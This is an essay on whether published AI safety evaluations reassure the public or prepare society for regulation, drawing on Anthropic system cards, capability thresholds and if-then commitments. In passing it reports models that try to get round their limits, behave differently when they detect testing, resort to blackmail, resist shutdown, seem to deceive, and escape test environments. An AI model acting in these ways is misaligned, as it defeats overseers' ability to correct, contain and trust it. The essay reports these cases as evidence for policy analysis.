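# Do safety tests of AI models prepare society for risk or reassure the public?

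## What are these tests, and what is the disagreement about?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for safety before release and publish many of the results. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. An alignment evaluation checks how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people, exceeds its instructions or resists correction.

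People who take AI risk seriously disagree about the effect of publishing safety test results. Some think it makes the danger look under control, so governments feel less pressure to regulate. Others think regulation will eventually need warnings, evidence and competent institutions, and that testing is how a society gets them in time.

### A test of ability and a test of behaviour

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the developer Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a single model with two levels of safeguards) gives a scale on which 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means saving an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights that few experts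 could supply. The biologists' median score was 2, and no specialist gave a 4. Two of the chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0.

Automated tests ran alongside. On two long virology tasks, which cover the design of a whole process for acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a virology quiz with images it scored 0.58, where human experts average about 0.22. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would slip past the screening that gene-synthesis companies run: it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. (Anthropic doubts that this last score tracks real-world success in either direction, and plans to drop the test.)

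A model that refuses to discuss weapons will score badly on all of these tests even if it has the abilities they measure. So Anthropic generally gave its testers an earlier version without the safeguards that cause such refusals, along with web search and research tools, and took several of the automated scores from that version too. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a half-hearted attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

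Anthropic's broadest test of behaviour is an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios and scores what it does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the announcement of a model that followed on 22 September, reports the best scores of any model so far on this audit. A narrower test looked at whether the model would cross the boundaries of its working environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than two earlier Claude models, and that Anthropic described every attempt as low in severity and self-reported. Tests of this kind have a particular weakness called evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

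### Who runs the tests, and where the results go

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran the majority of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, on several versions of the model as training went on, and based its final judgement on the version it planned to release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, as do third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. Third-party evaluators usually work quickly. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, had four with OpenAI's Astra, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR took no payment for the Opus 5.5 work, but it depends on the model's developer for access, and no law yet requires developers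 to give outsiders access.

Developers publish safety test results mainly in system cards, the reports they release with their models. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports covering all its models, most recently *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and keeps a "Transparency Hub" with short summaries for people who don't read the cards or reports. Some evaluators publish their own findings. SecureBio points out in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that a system card describes safeguards only as they were at launch. The group has begun testing released models repeatedly with the same 542 biology prompts, because a model's refusals can change from one day to the next.

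### One result, from the test to the news

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or restrict a model. It is usually part of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific precaution if a test shows a specific capability. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks from such capabilities, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

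Anthropic's version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the scarce specialists whose absence is the main obstacle now for a well-resourced team trying to develop a new kind.

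Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. It also did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold, which included a shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that take an expert to catch. Opus 5.5 therefore carries the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1.

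Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does and applies the protections. It judged that the model does not pass CB-2, though some of its own evidence is close to that threshold. In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it still placed that model below CB-2. The threshold has also been reworded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer one requires that a model replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it is not obvious that Mythos 5 would have stayed under the threshold as first worded.

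The public received a much simpler version of the result. The opening paragraphs of the launch announcement cover price and performance, the outside testers, the record score on the behavioural audit, and "the safeguards we've developed for our most capable models", but neither weapons threshold. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* relayed the message that the model had been thoroughly tested, including by METR. But METR described its work as preliminary and examined only whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic never claimed that METR had done these things, but a reader who sees METR's name in one sentence and the record alignment score in the next could easily assume it had.

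### The same finding as warning and as comfort

The finding can be read as a grim warning. A company is selling access to a model it has built, and it cannot confidently rule out that the model would help a science graduate towards a known weapon of mass killing. To prevent this, the company relies on classifiers that screen conversations, controls on who gets exemptions, a bounty for people who find holes in these protections, and security against theft of the model. With protections of this kind in place for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the remaining catastrophic risk at "low, but still not negligible". Other developers may build equally capable models with weaker protections or none.

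The same sentences can also be read as reassuring. The developer tested the model, found that it fell short of the more serious threshold, and applied the stricter protections anyway. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* accurately headed this part of the story "Safety safeguards tightened, not loosened".

Which reading people adopt depends a good deal on how the finding is presented. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had a broadly similar finding, that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. In a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, talked about someone trying to synthesise "something like COVID" and said that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". Sixteen months later, the CB-1 finding took up part of a paragraph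 in an executive summary.

### What publication is supposed to cause

The reassurance argument is that published tests make the risk look handled and so reduce pressure for regulation. On this account, when people learn that a company tested its model, that outsiders took part and that the model didn't reach the worst threshold, they conclude that somebody competent is watching and want a law a little less. This is an example of crowding out, in which support for one measure weakens because another appears to be dealing with the problem. Lawmakers then hear less from voters, while industry tells them that the voluntary system works. Developers, facing a weaker threat of law, have less reason to do anything more demanding than publish. Critics call it safety-washing when a company presents work as safety progress though it does little to reduce risk. But nobody has to be cynical for this to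 happen, since honest results published with all their caveats could have the same effect if the caveats don't reach readers.

The preparation argument is that tests supply the warnings, evidence and institutions needed when risks grow. A test can find a dangerous ability before anyone has used it to do harm, so that a developer that has promised to respond can add protections. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests can give lawmakers some of the proof they need sooner. The same report says lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Testing also trains people and produces methods that a regulator would otherwise have to assemble in a hurry from a small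 field, which one estimate quoted by NPR puts at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders check the reasoning. MCNAIR, an outside group, has reviewed the evidence Anthropic published for the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1.

Put this way, the two claims don't contradict each other, because one is about how much people demand regulation now and the other is about how well a society could regulate later. They can also be true of different audiences. A biosecurity official who reads the scoring tables may come away worried and better informed, while a voter who reads only the headline may be reassured. A single event can show both effects. The document that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies presented in September 2026 signalled no regulation for now, NPR reported, and it also contained a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.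 The claims are harder to reconcile when the audiences interact, because a well-informed official can do little if voters and their representatives have stopped asking for action.

Publishing results might also alarm people or habituate them. A frightening result can raise the demand for action, as Kaplan's remarks could have done. If alarming results keep coming and nothing visible follows, people may stop reacting. Anthropic's 2026 cards could have this second effect. The company gave the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, on Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. When Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that "the frog continues to boil." In the underlying results, graders estimated that the work teams produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus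 5.5. Still, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the new model fell short of the threshold. Readers who don't react to a fifth similar verdict may be getting used to danger, or they may have correctly noticed that not much changed.

### "Mainly" compared with what?

Whether tests mainly reassure or mainly prepare depends on how a world with published tests differs from one without them, and we can observe only the first. Suppose that 60% of voters wanted mandatory testing before the first system cards appeared and 70% want it now (the figures are invented). The cards may still have reassured voters, because incidents and rapid progress might have raised support to 80% without them, in which case the cards lowered it by ten percentage points. If support would otherwise have stayed at 60%, the cards raised it by ten points.

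Much of the disagreement is also about what would have happened if developers had not published test results. They might have tested privately, which would still have let them add safeguards but left outsiders uninformed. They might not have tested at all. Or governments, without a voluntary system to rely on, might have required tests by law. People who make the reassurance argument tend to have this last possibility in mind, while people who make the preparation argument more often imagine that developers would have disclosed nothing.

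A world without tests would also lack some of the events that the reports describe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Without the evaluations, those particular incidents and any alarm they caused would not have occurred.

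Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tests. For public opinion, researchers can come fairly close by telling some randomly chosen people about voluntary safety work, telling others nothing, and asking both groups what laws they want. Developers and lawmakers are too few, and too busy reacting to one another, for a similar experiment. The evidence about them has to come from what they did after particular results, and from a judgement about what they would have done anyway.

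## How could publishing safety tests weaken pressure for regulation?

According to the reassurance argument, when developers publish test results, people assume the risk is being managed, so fewer of them press for a law and lawmakers do less. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if all of them happen.

### What each link takes for granted

Developers publish less than the length of their system cards suggests. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that leading developers consistently report their scores on standard capability tests but leave most of the standard safety tests blank. These gaps may not stop the public from being reassured, because someone who reads that a company tested its model thoroughly may never ask for the scores. Published results can also be frightening. Leicht, in *The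 AI Eval Political Economy*, thinks that scary findings about new models attract media attention, and that this pushes evaluators towards them.

For people to conclude that somebody is managing the risk, they have to trust whoever ran the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which makes the case for outside audits of AI companies, reports growing public scepticism about corporate safety-washing, and polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies. People like that should be hard to soothe with a system card. But the same polling suggests that they also prefer independent experts to direct testing by the government. So an outside evaluator's name on a launch announcement could satisfy some of the demand that would otherwise go to the state. (Or these people want a law that makes independent evaluation compulsory. A preference about who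 does the testing doesn't settle it.)

The next assumption is that people treat tests and laws as substitutes, so that having one makes them feel less need for the other. They could just as easily treat them as complements. A person who learns that a company's own tests couldn't rule out that its model helps novices towards building a weapon may want a law for that reason. Experiments on voluntary safety efforts provide more direct evidence on this than intuition does.

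Finally, the argument assumes that lawmakers follow public opinion on AI and would pass regulation if the public were not reassured. If a legislature is deadlocked, or opposes regulation for other reasons, reassuring the public would prevent little regulation.

If 30% of voters hear about safety tests, half of those conclude the risk is under control, and a fifth of that half drop their support for a law they would otherwise have backed, support for the law falls by three percentage points (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03). These figures are invented, and any of them could be far off.

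Still, if tests weaken pressure for regulation by reassuring the public, they do so through several steps that each pass on only part of the effect, so the total tends to be small unless at least one step is very strong. Tests could also reassure legislators and their staff, who hear about them directly from companies and evaluators, and public demand would then matter little. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that treating AI evaluations as "standards" is useful in some respects but obscures important policy decisions in others. For example, how much help with a weapon is too much is a political choice, but a lawmaker who believes that technical experts have already set the standard may not notice it.

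When an evaluator truthfully reports that a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe, people who know little about AI and already think too little about its risks may think about them even less. Sharing mainly the alarming results, as some people recommend, would soon backfire, because officials who learned that they were hearing only bad news would start to discount it.

### Tests without laws behind them

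The critics who press the reassurance argument hardest think that evaluations do harm even when they mislead nobody, because the work takes up effort that could have gone into passing the laws on which evaluators' plans depend. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, gives as its first two assumptions that regulations require independent external audits and that they require action after a worrying result. The critics say no such regulations exist, so a company can release a model even after an evaluator finds it dangerous. As far as these critics know, no external evaluation has ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

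Defenders of safety testing reply that AI laws exist. The European Union has its AI Act, South Korea has a framework act, and California, New York and Texas have passed their own laws. The safety chapter of the EU act's code of practice calls for external evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. Defenders also say that evaluators often helped to get such laws passed and taken seriously.

Some regulation exists, but little compels a company to act on a bad test result. Developers choose whether to sign the European code, and a law can require a safety plan without stopping a release. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 were keeping their own promises. Defenders say evaluators helped pass laws but give no details, so their claim deserves the same caution as the critics' claim that evaluators hindered them.

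Another reply is that testing methods have to come before regulation, because lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a debate in which computer scientists propose solutions that may be infeasible or illegal and lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. If evaluators already have working methods and trained staff, a law only has to make compulsory what companies now do by choice. Legislators could instead create a powerful agency and let it invent the methods later, but that takes more political will, and the agency might stall before it achieved anything.

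This is a good reason to develop tests before there are laws, but it gives us less reason to expect the laws. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, a game-theory paper on testing, makes the related point that evaluation is much less useful alone than combined with tools such as commitments and penalties. A company that expects a penalty for a bad result has a reason to change its plans. Without a penalty, the company can decide for itself how to respond.

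### Where the people and money would have gone

The claim that testing diverts effort from regulation depends on what evaluators and their funders would have done otherwise. *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post by an observer puzzled by funders' apparent enthusiasm for evaluations, suggests that funders want good measurements so that people can show policymakers their warnings rest on more than a feeling. If funders do think this way, they were paying for tests as a step towards regulation rather than as an alternative to it.

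Money is easier to redirect from evaluation to campaigning than skills are. A donor can switch a grant to a campaign group, but an engineer who builds virology tests may have no talent for lobbying and no wish to try it. The critics suggest that evaluation work also attracts people who worry about extinction but would rather not say so in public. If so, those people seem unlikely to have become campaigners anyway.

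Some critics of safety testing have a stake in the debate. Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture, advises ControlAI, an AI policy nonprofit (Clearer Thinking, *Is AI going to ruin everything?*, 2025). Campaign groups and evaluators compete for some of the same donors, so each has a reason to think the other's work less valuable. Neither side has estimated how much money or how many people testing diverts from campaigning for regulation. It plausibly diverts some money, but I doubt that it diverts many people.

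ControlAI's own campaigners use published test results, such as a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's finding that a model resorted to blackmail in a test. The objection must therefore be to particular kinds of test, or to the way evaluators present them, rather than to publication itself.

### Who has to prove what

In 2023 leading AI experts warned publicly of a risk of extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely it is, when dangerous systems might appear and how to make them safe. Critics of evaluations think this disagreement is itself a reason to stop, and that a company that wants to continue should have to show that its research won't kill everyone. They argue that evaluations reverse this burden of proof, because development goes ahead until somebody demonstrates that a specific model is dangerous. *Shifting the burden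 of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that companies should develop tests that can prove their models safe and that, until they can, everyone should err on the side of caution.

Defenders answer that companies never had the burden of proving their models safe before release. In common-law countries, an activity is generally legal until a legislature restricts it, and those who want the restriction have to make the case for it. That is correct, but it concerns how a law gets passed, and the critics are mostly talking about what the law should require. They can accept that campaigners must persuade lawmakers and still object when evaluators offer those lawmakers a system that allows release by default.

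Companies never had the burden of proving their models safe, so it is wrong to say that evaluations "shift" it away from them. Evaluations may still make the existing default look respectable, depending on how a developer treats an unclear result. If a test clearly shows a dangerous ability, almost any sensible rule calls for precautions. If the result is unclear, a developer that tests its models could either take precautions until the model is shown to be safe or go without them until it is shown to be dangerous. Anthropic followed the first rule for Mythos 5.1 at the lower weapons threshold.

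Available tests may be unable to prove that a model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on a model's abilities, reliably forecast future models' abilities, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. The UK's AI Security Institute says that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". If no available test can prove safety, a law that demanded proof would in practice halt development. Many of the critics want such a halt. Some of the defenders would be sympathetic but think it politically hopeless, and much of the dispute about evaluations is really about whether to seek one.

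*Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposes a less drastic way to move the burden. Regulation would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For instance, a developer might assume that its testers brought out as much of the model's ability as a determined criminal could. The developer would have to defend that assumption, and outsiders could challenge it without first building a better test.

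Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show that a product is both safe and effective before they sell it. Public outrage over the thalidomide disaster created the political pressure for that law, and legislators could build on an existing agency and earlier statutes. People who think published AI safety tests reassure the public expect them to weaken this kind of outrage, while those who think the tests prepare society expect them to improve the groundwork for regulation.

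### Silence about extinction

The critics also say that evaluators avoid the subject of extinction, and that listeners take this silence as neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent. They cite web searches for the word "extinction" that found nothing on the AI Security Institute's site, one result on Apollo's and two on METR's.

A search for one word is a crude measure. METR describes its purpose partly in terms of "global catastrophe", and its founder, Barnes, presented evaluations to an audience of effective altruists as a promising way to reduce existential risk in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023). METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also warns that testing before release, the focus of most company policies and of METR's own past work, is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Such testing suits products that mainly endanger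 the customer, like cars and children's toys, but an AI model may do damage while it is still inside the company.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that evaluators' public language is mild. It is harder to tell whether the mildness reassures anyone, because people rarely notice a missing word unless they expect to hear it. Alfour (2026) himself says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most laypeople and policymakers have not heard of extinction risks from AI, and that most policy organisations care too much about respectability to tell them. If he is right, evaluators have missed a chance to inform most people, but their silence can't be reassuring people about a risk they have never heard of.

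The claim makes more sense for officials who know the debate. An official who has read the experts' warning might infer that there is no emergency if the people who examine the models most closely talk only, and carefully, about scores. The evidence for this comes from the critics' own conversations, so it remains a reasonable guess. Evaluators depend on companies for access, which gives them a motive for restraint but doesn't show how anyone interprets that restraint.

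### An older suspicion

People made similar complaints about other industries before AI companies published system cards. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" for practices such as hotels asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, which also cut the hotels' laundry costs. Animal welfare campaigners use "humanewashing" for practices such as putting a picture of a rustic farm on a carton of factory-farmed eggs. Writers on AI risk adapted the idea as "safety-washing". They worried that it would create a false sense of security, and that a company that had already won approval for looking safe would have less reason to do expensive safety work.

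Recent use of the term is more specific. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), citing 2024 work by Ren and colleagues, applies it to organisations that appear safe because they disclose information or satisfy formal metrics that do little for safety. It proposes aiming disclosure rules at substantive safety outcomes. The charge is hard to apply to a whole system card, because one card can describe both a protection that reduces risk and a score that means very little.

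### Waiting for proof

Some lawmakers say they will act once the evidence is in. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks. They add that industries used the language of "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

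Safety tests can help lawmakers delay regulation. A lawmaker can promise to regulate when a test shows real danger, then treat each result below the threshold as a reason to wait for the next model. Because tests can miss abilities that a model has, a model may become dangerous before any test shows it.

The tobacco industry set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, ostensibly to support research on smoking and health, and promoted genuine independent studies that happened to favour its position. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) calls promoting favourable studies in this way "selective sharing" and uses a computer model of scientists and policymakers to show that it can, in principle, be very effective. It works because research on difficult, probabilistic questions produces some results on each side.

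Passing on only favourable results can strongly mislead readers, even if every study is honest. Suppose a study finds no harm 90% of the time if a product is harmless, and 40% of the time if it is harmful. Ten teams study a harmful product, and six find harm while four don't. A reader who starts out undecided and sees all ten results should put the odds that the product is harmful at about 1,800 to 1. If the industry passes on only the four favourable studies and the reader takes them for the whole record, each one multiplies the odds of harmlessness by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Together, they make the reader 96% confident that the product is harmless.

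AI companies have similar opportunities. They run many tests on each model and choose which results to announce. Hiscott cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark and released a different version. She also cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them.

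The comparison with tobacco fails on disclosure, which is central to that history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and they concealed it while campaigning to undermine the same findings elsewhere. Several AI developers, by contrast, publish alarming results about their own products, and some of their leaders talk openly about catastrophe. A reader who doubts the optimistic opening of a launch announcement can often check it against a long system card. Developers are still selective, but mostly in what they emphasize. This is less serious than suppressing results, though it may be nearly as effective at reassuring people who never read the card.

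The evidence on AI also differs from the evidence on smoking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, while the first American regulation, a one-line warning on packets, came in 1966. People who called for more proof in those years were often asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. A lawmaker who asks how likely one is may be asking in good faith, but that doesn't make it safe to wait for an answer.

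Companies also don't seem to be giving regulators large amounts of technical material, at least in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments to American federal agencies on AI policy. Businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters or cite formal literature at higher rates. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations. The study covers formal procedures, so it can't rule out influence through private meetings or funding.

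The remedies that these writers draw from tobacco are hard to reconcile with the reassurance argument, because they would lead to more testing and more publication. The California report's lesson is that transparency has to be mandatory. Casper and colleagues want the first regulations to help governments identify and study AI risks. Hiscott favours rules about process, such as duties to register models and document risky behaviour. She compares these to nutrition labels rather than bans on ingredients. If publication reliably calmed people, such rules could weaken demand for the stricter ones meant to follow. Hiscott sees a version of this danger in company leaders who stress the risks, because they may be presenting themselves as the only people able to solve them, and regulators who rely on them for guidance could end up with a false sense that everything is under control.

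## How could tests made now help when risks grow?

A safety test could help later even if it doesn't change any laws today. The argument that tests prepare society relies on early warnings, safeguards promised in advance, evidence for lawmakers, and the people and methods that testing produces. Each of these can fail for its own reasons.

### Catching an ability early

The most direct way to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would be to give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, and see whether they succeed more often than a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, describes some substitutes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Researchers can have novices attempt the hardest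 laboratory steps with a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, note where the novices most needed help, and write quick automated test questions based on those points. The cheapest option is to quiz the model on biology and chemistry.

Quizzes can give early warning because they are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on virology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus. If a model does well, the developer has a reason to run harder tests. There is a buffer between passing the quiz and being able to do the real task, and a developer who adds protections during it doesn't have to measure the dangerous ability exactly.

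For this to work, abilities have to appear in roughly that order, with enough time in between to respond. Testers have to bring out most of what the model can do, and they have to test often enough that a model doesn't go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, thinks capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect, partly because researchers don't yet understand the way many abilities grow as models get larger, or how different abilities relate to one another. Once models pass most of the quick, easy tests, as Anthropic (2026) reports of its own models in biology, those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. They are also too easy for a pass to show that the risk is high.

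### Promises with a condition attached

Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment starts with a "tripwire", an ability that triggers the promise. Here the tripwire is the ability to advise someone who has a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who can't meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when a model gets close to the tripwire.

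People who disagree about the present danger can still agree on a promise to build safeguards if a model reaches a tripwire. Suppose that testing costs a company $1 million and the safeguards would cost another $50 million (the figures are invented). A sceptic who sees a 2% chance that the next model reaches the tripwire can accept the promise because its expected cost is only $2 million (1 + 0.02 × 50). Someone who puts the chance at 60% can accept it because they think the company will probably have to build the safeguards.

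The agreement lasts only as long as both can tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic and led the redesign of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the early thinking behind these policies overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about risk. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they may be unable to make a convincing case either that a risk is low or that it is high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of winning global action. In the grey zone, the sceptic and the worried person resume their original argument, now over how to read a test score.

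A developer can still add protections whenever it can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. This policy is reasonable when the safeguard costs little, such as a classifier that blocks some biology questions, but it is much harder to sustain when the promised response is to stop developing new models. An expensive response also gives the developer a motive to decide that its model hasn't reached the tripwire.

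*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what promises people would have written in 2020. They might have called for a pause if AI systems seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done these things, or nearly done them, so companies should pause. The exercise is a little unfair, because hindsight lets the writer choose conditions that models have already met. But it is a good reason to write conditions down early, before companies have a new product whose release depends on them. Karnofsky worries that a company could write a condition too early and be bound, years later, to do something that no longer helps.

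He never expected voluntary promises to be enough. In 2024 he wrote that nobody should count on them to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also allowed for "escape clauses" that would release a careful company from its promises if a less careful rival got close to building something more capable. The promises were meant partly as prototypes for regulation. He thought they suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which a government may handle best by noticing and reacting to them.

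### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers who act early have to guess which abilities matter, which tests detect them and which safeguards work. A rule based on a bad guess can last for years, because companies organise themselves around it and some come to benefit from it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the history of the internet to argue that early design and governance choices can shape how a system develops long afterwards. Waiting for better evidence avoids this mistake but leaves people exposed, a trade-off called the evidence dilemma.

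More research would help, but it is slow. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with older industries. In nuclear power, risk assessment deals with a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators look at a medicine's effects on health measures defined in advance. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so the possible harms are many and vague, and for the worst of them there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could easily take decades. For some risks, he adds, well-grounded answers may be impossible until systems that clearly pose those risks exist.

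Karnofsky suggests that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing rough versions early and revising them often. Some people would instead delay AI development until risk management has matured, and others would delay regulation while development continues. He thinks both options look less appealing once one considers how long the wait could be. If companies work this way, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it lists as open than to complain that the framework lacks rigour.

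Revising safety rules often, as companies do with their products, makes sense when nobody has good methods yet. The comparison with products is weakest for the most serious risks, because a faulty app usually leads to complaints and a fix, while a faulty safeguard against weapons may show no sign of trouble until someone gets past it. Frequent revision also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has improved its rules or relaxed them.

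### Disclosure that a government can check

Lawmakers can also design the first law mainly to gather evidence for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, defends this approach and explains how to carry it out. Because AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. It also gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. The main example is California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

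A law of this kind makes both mistakes in the evidence dilemma less harmful. If legislators are wrong about which risks matter, they have imposed some paperwork, which they can change without dismantling an industry's safeguards. If the risks are real, they find out sooner. For example, a company that claims its model can't guide a novice towards a weapon would have to produce the tests behind the claim. An official could then ask how many attempts the testers made, whether they used a version of the model that refuses such questions, and what happens when somebody else repeats the test. A careless claim in a voluntary system card is less likely to be exposed.

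Verification is harder because officials need staff who can judge the evidence, and sometimes access to the model itself. Even then, because the company designed the tests, officials may confirm that it did everything it described but learn nothing about a danger it never looked for. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 shouldn't be the final law. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

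The approach also depends on lawmakers revisiting the rules when the evidence arrives. In California, at least the governor has done so. On 18 November 2026, a little over a year after signing SB 53, Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). However, the announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so it is hard to say how much the disclosures added to the alarm these incidents would have caused anyway.

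### People and methods that a law can use

In his 2026 post, Karnofsky argues that in the current political climate, it is much easier for a law to require something developers already do than something nobody does yet. The policymakers he has dealt with care a great deal about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry too much. A requirement to publish a safety framework is now a substantial part of several laws that have passed or come close to passing. When he wrote, no law requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions, had come close.

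This supports the preparation argument, but if lawmakers require only precautions that companies have already shown to be affordable, they may never require one that no company would adopt voluntarily, however much it would reduce the risk.

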